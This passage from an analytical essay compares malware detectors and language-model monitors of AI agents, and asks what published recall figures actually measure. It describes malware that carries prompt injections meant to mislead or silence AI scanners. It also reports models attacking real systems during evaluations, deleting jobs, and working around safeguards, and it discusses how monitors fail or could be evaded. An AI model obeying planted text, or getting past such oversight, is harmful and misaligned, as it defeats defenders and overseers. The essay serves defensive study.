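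The effort an attacker needs for a first success is therefore the better measure for comparing detectors, but a single figure for it can mislead. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer who quoted only the five hours would describe only the best-protected part of the system. The time also varied across different providers' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

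The figure also depends on whose hours it includes. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest system needed 30 hours, but that number excludes everyone who failed. All the people who tried spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, which may still be less than a beginner would need and far more than an expert with good tools would need.

Slowing an attacker down helps most when the defender can use the extra time. An attacker who sends 660,000 queries to a company's servers gives the company many chances to notice, and AISI advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic, not just within single exchanges. Defenders lose those chances when attackers can download the filter and test attacks on their own computers, and a company gains little from flags it never acts on.

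The same measure could show how language models compare with signatures, since a determined attacker can presumably beat both. But none of these studies meets the equal-effort standard set out above, because none tested signatures. Nasr and colleagues' 12 defences include no signature filter, and Hackett and colleagues, Anthropic, and Davies and colleagues tested only trained classifiers. A list of forbidden phrases might well be evaded after a handful of tries, but these studies didn't measure how many it would take.

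## What real attackers do, and how detectors hold up over time

The attackers in the tests described so far were researchers, competition entrants or programs that researchers had written. Unlike those tests, records of real attacks show how often attackers try to evade detection, and whether a detector that works on one year's malware still works on the next year's. The main weakness of these records is that they contain only malware that somebody recognised.

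### What the record leaves out

Let u be the share of all malware that nobody has recognised. A detector's true recall is then

true recall = (1 − u) × recall on recognised malware + u × recall on unrecognised malware.

A test set can supply only the first of the two recall figures on the right. Much of the unrecognised malware has already got past some detector, so a new detector will probably catch a smaller share of it than of recognised malware, which would make its published recall too high. Suppose a fifth of all npm malware is unrecognised. If IntelGuard would catch 74% of that fifth, as it did of the malware GuardDog missed, its true recall is 90%, not the published 94%. If it would catch 30%, its true recall is 81%. Nobody knows how much malware is unrecognised or what share of it a detector would catch, so nobody can correct the published figure.

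Koi Security found a clear example of malware missing from the record. In February 2024, OpenSSF Package Analysis identified one version of an npm package as malicious. The package imitated a popular code-checking plugin and sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker. The publisher went on releasing new versions that did the same thing, and no vulnerability database listed the one Koi later examined. npm removed none of the versions. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads by December 2025. Researchers who compile a test set from such databases, as Guo and colleagues partly did, would leave the later versions out. In this case the omission would hardly distort recall, because the later versions were missing only because nobody had checked them, and a detector that caught the listed version would probably catch the others.

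Some malware is missing from malware datasets because detectors failed to flag it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026. A month later, none of VirusTotal's static engines flagged it, although Apple's built-in scanner had a signature for that exact file. A researcher who took labels from those engines in June would have labeled the file harmless and counted a false alarm against any detector that flagged it.

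The same problem affects counts of how much damage malware does. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI, though in a few cases the only link was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of them reached computers in real use. Most such malware may fail, but the 405 samples could not have included any that nobody had detected, because they came from the company's own analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research.

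### Most known npm malware doesn't hide

Of the 6,420 malicious packages in the npm comparison, 80.3% used no evasion technique. Guo and colleagues searched for eight kinds of evasion with 53 pattern rules, and an expert reviewed every match. They attribute the result to npm's openness: the registry did not scan packages before publication, so simple attacks still worked and attackers had little reason to disguise them.

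This explanation is plausible and fits the trend over time. The share of packages with any evasion fell from 37.8% among those published up to 2020 to 22.1% among those from 2024 and 2025. But the missing malware could produce the same figures. Well-disguised packages are the least likely to enter a collection, and a package whose disguise none of the 53 rules covers would be counted as undisguised. The 80.3% therefore describes the malware that people found, and the share among all npm malware is probably lower.

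It also means that recall on npm malware mostly measures how well detectors catch attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection. If npm began blocking packages before publication, attackers would have a reason to try evading detectors, and the published figures would be a poor guide to recall on later packages.

On the packages that did use evasion, IntelGuard detected 81.3% on average and OSSGadget, the signature tool, 81.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that both withstand evasion because they compare the package with something outside it, either a retrieved example or a fixed pattern. A simpler explanation for OSSGadget's result is that it flags most packages. It flagged 79% of the harmless ones, so it showed almost no ability to tell them from disguised malware. Similarly, Packj's static mode caught 86% of packages with obfuscated strings but flagged about the same share of harmless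 ones. IntelGuard flagged only 1.5% of harmless packages, so it can tell the two apart. The 81.3% and 81.2% are averages across eight evasion techniques, which range from 31 to 541 packages each, so they aren't the recall on all disguised packages together.

Packages that combined two or three obfuscation techniques got past more detectors than those with one, but packages with four or more were caught by the most detectors. Guo and colleagues suggest that heavy obfuscation is itself conspicuous. Again, the heavily disguised packages that succeeded may be missing from the collection.

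Some real attackers do adapt. Saul, Chia and Jiang (2026), in *Trident*, cite an earlier finding that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes one attacker's set-up for testing malware against commercial security products. Neither source shows what share of attackers test their malware in these ways.

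### Recall from 2021 to 2025

Guo and colleagues also sorted the packages by publication date and calculated recall for each period. Three detectors trained on older malware had much lower recall on later packages. A version of the classifier SAP that uses a single decision tree fell from 87.15% in 2021 to 39.49% in 2023. ProfMal, a classifier that analyses a package's behaviour as a graph, fell from 90.42% to 65.93% over the same years. Cerebro, the detector built on BERT, fell from 76.61% in 2022 to 27.04% in 2024 and 2025.

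The usual explanation for such a decline is concept drift, a change over time in the data that a detector receives. Guo and colleagues found that malicious packages had become simpler. The average malicious package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, and obfuscation became less common between 2022 and 2023. Many attackers had stopped collecting information about the victim's computer step by step and just ran a single command. A program that does this looks much like a build script and stands out less than one that makes a dozen suspicious calls. Guo and colleagues call the change "concept convergence", because malware moved closer to harmless code. It is still drift in the broad sense, but a defender who made the common assumption that malware grows more sophisticated would have prepared for the wrong change.

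The size of SAP's fall may not be typical of trained classifiers, because its developers trained it on only 102 samples. But ProfMal, which had newer training data, also declined in the same year. SAP's decision tree partly recovered in 2024 and 2025, although nobody had improved it. In those years attackers made more use of installation scripts, a feature it happened to measure.

GuardDog's recall also dipped and then recovered to 91.42%, and Guo and colleagues attribute the recovery to its maintainers' updates to the rules. IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91% in every period from 2021 onwards. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its retrieved examples, which don't depend on how malicious code looks in a particular year.

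Both tools were tested with hindsight. The researchers ran each one with fixed settings on the packages from every year, so GuardDog's recovery shows that its current rules suit recent malware, not what it would have caught at the time. IntelGuard's knowledge base came from threat reports published over the same years as the malware, so it was up to date for most of the period. A test of ageing would freeze the knowledge base at the end of 2021 and run the tool on all packages published later. The results show that a detector can keep up if somebody keeps supplying it with new rules or reports, but not that a language model would keep up without them.

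A study of Android apps has a similar limitation, because its language-model detector relies on experts or existing anti-malware software to label new apps, and they must recognise new kinds of malware first. In *Concept Drifts, Detector Evolves*, Ma, Shen and colleagues trained three older detectors on apps from 2020 and tested them on apps from the next five years, using over 130,000 apps in all. The detectors' average F1 score dropped by about 0.1 late in the first year and by about 0.3 after the second. The study's own system, LLMalware, needs no retraining. It has a language-model agent compare each app with a knowledge base of labelled ones, and its F1 score was about 8% higher than those of the systems it was compared with.

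### A language model that writes the rules

The detector in *Trident* uses a language model mainly to write rules, which then do most of the classifying. Saul and colleagues obtained reports on how about 91,000 Windows programs from 2019 and 2020 behaved when run in isolated environments. Of these programs, 50,090 were malicious. Gemini 3 Pro processed the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the first month and wrote 13,998 rules for the behaviour it flagged as suspicious.

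The researchers then discarded every rule that flagged a harmless program in a validation set, along with rules that didn't work properly, which left 8,648. This check matters because a single report doesn't show a language model how common a behaviour is. In one case, Gemini labelled a harmless program as malware partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned that behaviour into a rule, it flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, showing that it was a poor sign of malice.

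Many of the remaining rules describe the same behaviour, so Saul and colleagues grouped them. The rules classify a program as harmless if no group matches it, malicious if more than six do, and uncertain otherwise. The full system, Trident, combines this result with that of a trained classifier that examines the file without running it. If the two disagree, Trident uses Gemini's classification of the behaviour report as the deciding vote, with a separate procedure for ties.

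The table gives average results for the 12 months after the training month, except for Gemini, whose figures come from a random sample of 1,000 reports. The last column is based on 73 harmless items per malicious one, the ratio used for PyPI in earlier examples. The true ratio for Windows programs may be quite different.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
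| Gemini 3 Pro reading each report | 96.2% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% | 45% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 84% |
| Trained classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% | 93% |
| Trained classifier, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 94% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 98% |

Gemini's recall is almost as high as Trident's, but its false-positive rate is nearly 300 times as high. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking what the model flagged as suspicious against harmless programs and combining it with other evidence.

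Trident also held up better over time than the trained classifier. Both began with an F1 score of 0.975, and a year later Trident's was unchanged while the classifier's had fallen to 0.91. The rules helped most with new families of malware, because these often behave like older ones even when their files look different. In the first test month, the classifier missed 50% of the malware from families absent from its training data, while the rules with Gemini missed 24%. By the last month, the classifier also missed 15% of the malware from families it had been trained on, compared with 3% for the rules.

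When Saul and colleagues instead retrained the classifier every month, using expert labels for 1% of the previous month's programs, it came close to Trident's results. Trident's main advantage is that it needed no new labels, although it requires running every program first.

The malware that the rules missed mostly had very short reports. Some of it had crashed, and some had probably detected the test environment and done nothing. The runtime auditor for agent skills had the same problem. The trained classifier doesn't need the program to run, which is one reason the combination did better than either part.

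Saul and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the evidence on drift. Gemini 3 Pro is several years newer than the programs, so it may have learned about the later malware before it wrote rules based on the first month. They checked several dozen of its responses and found no sign that it had memorised labels for particular files, but it may still have learned more generally which behaviours would remain common. They also didn't adapt any malware to Trident or include a conventional signature scanner in the comparison.

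### Malware with messages for AI scanners

Some real malware now contains prompt injections written for AI scanners. These injections have no effect when the program runs. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counts 84 such samples in four families that Cisco's Talos research group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. By comparison, Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025.

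The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, which Google's threat researchers reported in real attacks, includes a comment falsely describing the script as harmless. Talos later found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. A signature for that comment would catch all ten scripts, and Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. But a rule broad enough to catch reworded versions might also flag harmless files, such as security tools that contain examples of these messages.

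The npm package that Koi Security examined also contained a claim that it was safe. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that claim, and Koi doesn't know whether the claim fooled any other tool.

Other attackers try to stop the model from giving a verdict. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment intended to make a model refuse to analyse the file. ESET doesn't identify a scanner that the comment stopped. The Mac malware that SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI agent abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. VirusTotal's failure to detect the file isn't evidence that they do, because the engines involved were static.

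According to ESET, the security companies Socket and StepSecurity found both kinds of message in malicious PyPI packages from a campaign called Hades. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company still quarantined six of the campaign's packages within 30 minutes of their publication.

Two tests show that the messages can work. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), of the software company JFrog, gave several models a real sample from the related Shai-Hulud campaign. ChatGPT, DeepSeek, a local Qwen model and Gemini's chatbot all identified the malware and the planted text. Claude returned a refusal in every set-up, and so did Gemini when called through its programming interface. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code correctly before a separate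 safety filter cut it off. Cohen tested only one file, and the companies may have changed their filters since. Fetterman reports that the most effective messages produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. We would also need the failure rate on the same files without the messages to tell how much of that they caused.

Researchers have made real samples defeat some models in tests, but in the cases described by Koi, ESET and SentinelLABS, no deployed scanner is known to have let malware through because of such a message. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. These cases became public because somebody noticed the malware, and a message that worked perfectly would have left nothing to report. Attackers can also try to hide text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills, reports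 this for some malicious agent skills.

Whether a refusal lets malware through depends on what the scanner does next. JFrog's Cohen warns against treating a refusal as a clean result and advises sending the file to static analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. In this case, simple rules would have been enough to flag the package, since it claimed to contain only type definitions but ran a script on installation.

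A scanner could also count every refusal as an alarm. In the *Trident* study, Gemini's filter blocked 3 of 500 reports on malicious programs and none of 500 on harmless ones, so this policy would have raised recall from 96.2% to 96.8% without adding a false alarm. But with only 500 harmless reports, the true refusal rate on harmless programs could still be as high as 0.6%. That would be 20 times Trident's false-positive rate, so an operator would need to measure the refusal rate before relying on this policy.

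## What the results imply for language models that monitor AI agents

Companies that build AI agents also use language models to catch misconduct by those agents. A coding agent takes far more actions than people can read, so a second model, the monitor, reads the record of those actions, and often the agent's written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. This is much the same job as screening packages or emails, except that the possible attacker is the company's own model.

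Monitoring is part of AI control, the safety measures meant to work even if the AI being overseen tries to defeat them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that developers need both control and alignment, the effort to make models behave well in the first place, because models still occasionally misbehave.

### Fixed rules for agents

For AI agents, the counterpart of a signature is a fixed rule about commands, files or network access. Anthropic describes several in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, keep a list of permitted commands, and any other command usually needs a person's approval. Some agents can reach only listed websites. Automatic tests check that new code doesn't connect computers that are supposed to stay separate.

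A malware signature describes something known to be bad, while most of these rules describe what is allowed. They can therefore stop a new kind of misconduct if it needs a forbidden command or connection. But they can't tell a harmful use of a permitted command from a harmless one, so the gap between capability and intent remains. They also raise many false alarms. Anthropic reports that employees review commands with little caution, probably because almost every command they see is harmless. Axelsson predicted the same of people who watch intrusion alarms.

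Rules also fail when someone misconfigures them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, and several models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Anthropic publishes no recall for its rules, so they can't be compared with its language-model monitors on the same cases.

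### What the published recall figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for monitors. The first four rows of the table come from the February report, in which the monitor was Claude Opus 4.5. The rest come from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor by then was Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test cases | How they were made | Was the agent told to hide its actions? | Recall |
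|---|---|---|---|
| 187 subtle attacks | Synthetic records, partly written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not stated | 91% |
| 37 simple attacks from AISI | Generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 100% |
| 46 attacks from outside researchers | Red-team exercise | Not stated | 98% |
| 5 real records | Edited by hand to add sabotage | No, people added it | 5 of 5 |
| SHADE-Arena | Agent given a secret side task | Yes | 97% |
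| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 cases | Mythos Preview completed a secret side task | Yes | 93% |
| Dangerous or scheming behaviour | Synthetic records | Not stated | 100% |
| 7 records of reckless or insecure behaviour | Real internal use | No | 5 of 7 |

Recall was lowest on real misconduct. With only seven cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, so the low figure may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that recall on invented misconduct carries over to real misconduct. The perfect score on five edited records is also weak evidence, since a monitor with a true recall of 55% would catch all five about one time in twenty.

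The secret side tasks come closest to the situation that control is meant for, because the agent had a reason to hide what it was doing. But the prompt told the agent about the side task, and Anthropic points out that this may make the secret harder to keep than a goal acquired in training.

A separate monitor reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning. It flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealth, but only 72% of single pieces of reasoning written by a model playing a misaligned role. It sometimes did not flag cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Whether those count as misses depends on what the monitor is for, because nothing harmful happened but Anthropic would have liked to know about them.

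Monitors, like other detectors, catch less under adaptive pressure, so these figures are best compared with recall on fixed test sets.

In April, Anthropic reported that the monitor in the lower half of the table flagged 1% of the internal traffic it checked, and the output-only monitor 1.2%. Anthropic doesn't publish false-positive rates, but they must be close to those figures, since nearly all of this traffic is presumably harmless. An earlier version of the first monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, flagged 0.3% of traffic and caught 70% of the Minimal-LinuxBench cases. The newer version caught many more attacks but flagged about three times as much traffic. The February report gives only a count of roughly 10,000 flags a week.

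OpenAI has published less. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real deployment in several respects. OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flagged every case employees had flagged independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misconduct. For example, if they noticed 10 obvious cases out of 100, a monitor could catch all 10 and miss the other 90.

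*Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless items they correctly pass, so random guessing scores 0.25. This score is fairer than recall alone, but it weights misses and false alarms equally. A monitor with 99% recall and 9% false positives scores 0.90, and so does one with 91% recall and 1% false positives. When almost everything is harmless, the first monitor raises about nine times as many false alarms.

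### From a flag to a person

A flag is useful only if somebody looks at it. Anthropic's monitors produce far more flags than its researchers can read, so a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. GovAI criticises the company for reporting how often the monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how often those flags get through the later filters and reach a person.

The April update contains one small test of this. Anthropic inserted five records from a red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. The same stage discarded 95% of all flags, and it also dropped real misconduct. Mythos Preview had twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through the pipeline, so recall on these two incidents fell from 100% at the monitor to zero at the reviewer.

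Anthropic's August risk report tested the second stage further. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the stage reduced false positives about 185-fold but lost most of the true positives on two test sets. He considers this tolerable if the losses are random, because enough misconduct would still be flagged to reveal a problem, but much worse if the filter consistently loses the same kind of misconduct.

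Monitors can also miss misconduct because they don't read everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, lists sampling rates of 100% for some traffic and 25%, 0.2% and 0.02% for other kinds. Sampling matters less when misconduct extends over many steps. If misconduct is visible in ten steps and the system samples each step independently at a rate of 25%, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 94%. At 0.2%, the chance is only 2%, however good the monitor is. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk were in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

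In another incident, an agent whose traffic was not monitored deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic learned of the deletions from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Incidents without a denominator

As with malware, we can't calculate a monitor's recall from records of real incidents, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

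Anthropic first reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases of models attacking real systems. A larger search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of models involved to four. This makes it less likely that many more cases exist, but the recall of the scan used in the search is unknown. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic did the first review only after similar events at OpenAI, so its routine monitoring had not flagged the cases.

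Recall also doesn't measure delay, so a monitor that reads records afterwards gets full credit for a case it flags months later. GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection. A two-month delay may be acceptable for a flaw in unreleased code, but not for an action that immediately affects outsiders.

These incidents suggest that much of the misconduct monitors currently face is not hidden. Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity cases found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, that all of them were attempts to solve the assigned exercises, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task. For misconduct of this kind, recall on unaltered items is a reasonable guide to how much a monitor will catch. The results on adaptive attackers become relevant if an agent tries to avoid notice, or if training makes its misconduct harder to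 notice without the agent intending it.

### Training can hide misconduct without an attacker

Suppose a developer sets a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies it to a model's written reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After training with the penalty, it takes 60 and mentions 30 of them.

A monitor that catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning and no others would see its recall fall from 90% before the penalty to 50% after it, without any change to the monitor. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop of two thirds and miss that the unmentioned ones had tripled.

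Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a better score. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the score, training can make the model stop mentioning shortcuts as well as stop taking them. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists and isn't trying to deceive its overseers.

When an AI agent is trained using a monitor's verdicts, the closest parallel in security is an attacker who uses a detector's verdicts to refine an item. In the agent's case, the training process makes the refinements and can repeat them over a very large number of examples, and the developer decides what the training rewards.

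Even a developer that intends to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the code that scores it can expose the reasoning by accident. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. The error affected Mythos Preview and two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

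A weaker form of the same pressure is harder to avoid. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors but does act on what they find. To limit the effect, it uses separate material to train the fix and to test whether it worked, and keeps the monitors out of both. Mowshowitz argues that any routine use of monitoring results in training decisions will still favour models whose misconduct is harder to see. Both can be right, since separating the data slows this process without ending it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much pressure remains.

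### How monitored agents differ from security attackers

The failure of security detectors against adaptive attackers is evidence about monitors only to the extent that the two situations are alike, and they differ in at least six ways.

The attackers in the security tests usually saw the detector's verdict, and sometimes a score or an explanation. An agent normally sees none of this if its record is reviewed later, which favours the monitor. A monitor that blocks actions immediately does reveal that it blocked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task leaves the agent little opportunity to use what it has learned. The monitor loses the advantage of giving little feedback if its verdicts are used to train the agent.

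An agent at work all day has many opportunities to misbehave, but this helps it less than it helps a phisher. In its argument, Anthropic assumes that an agent acts against its developer with the same probability p at each of n opportunities. The chance that it does so exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This is highest when p = 1/n, and that maximum falls toward 37% as n grows. The agent is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice, and each further attempt is another chance to catch it. If the monitoring system has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one in five.

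Repeated tries helped the phisher in the earlier example, who needed only one success, but here they may help the defender, who may need only one detection. This argument doesn't cover cases where a single success causes irreversible harm. The attempts also may not be independent, since a monitor that misses one is likely to miss others like it. Mowshowitz adds that a serious attempt may look much like the minor misconduct that companies already see and tolerate, so catching it once may not reveal that it was serious.

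A phisher loses almost nothing when an email is blocked, but detecting one copy of an AI model can lead the developer to investigate, restrict or retrain every copy, because they all share the same weights. This could be the monitor's greatest advantage, but only if people act on what it finds. Anthropic acknowledges it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, and expects they might miss subtle cases. The risk of being caught also deters only an agent that takes it into account, and an agent that is simply pursuing its task may not.

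Attackers can often download a scanner and study it, whereas agents don't normally have a copy of their monitor. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, the models did not name the ones Anthropic already knew about. The company withholds those details from its public reports, partly to keep them out of future training data. This secrecy favours the monitor for now, but one leak can end the advantage, and Anthropic concedes that its measures rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity".

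In SkillMutator's tests, stronger scanners caught far more attacks than weaker ones. An agent therefore has an advantage when its monitor is a weaker model, and companies often have to monitor their newest model with an older one, as Anthropic did when it used Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview.

Unlike a malware scanner, the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't consider this reliable in general, but it expects complicated plans to leave some trace, because its models do better on hard tasks when they reason in writing. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. However, this protection may be weakening. On SHADE-Arena, when reasoning at length, earlier models completed the secret task unnoticed about 0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Records of what an agent did don't depend on its reasoning, and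 runtime evidence was also the most stable kind for agent skills.

Serious misconduct by agents appears to be much rarer than malware on a package registry, which makes the monitor's task harder. According to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safeguards, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). That figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught, so the true share could be higher.

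Suppose exactly 0.01% of completions involve misconduct and a monitor flags 1% of all completions, as in April. Out of a million completions, 100 would involve misconduct and the monitor would flag 10,000. Even if it caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be correct, compared with 46% in the PyPI example. A second stage that cut the 9,900 false alarms 185-fold would leave about 54. If it also discarded 60 of the 100 real cases, 43% of the remaining flags would be correct. A small team could review those 94 flags but not the original 10,000, so the second stage may be worth having despite the real cases it discards.

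The base rate also depends on what the agents are doing. In one cybersecurity challenge run by AISI with the usual safeguards removed, 10 of 122 runs led to unapproved actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. If a monitor caught all 10 and flagged 1% of the other runs, about 90% of its alarms would be correct.
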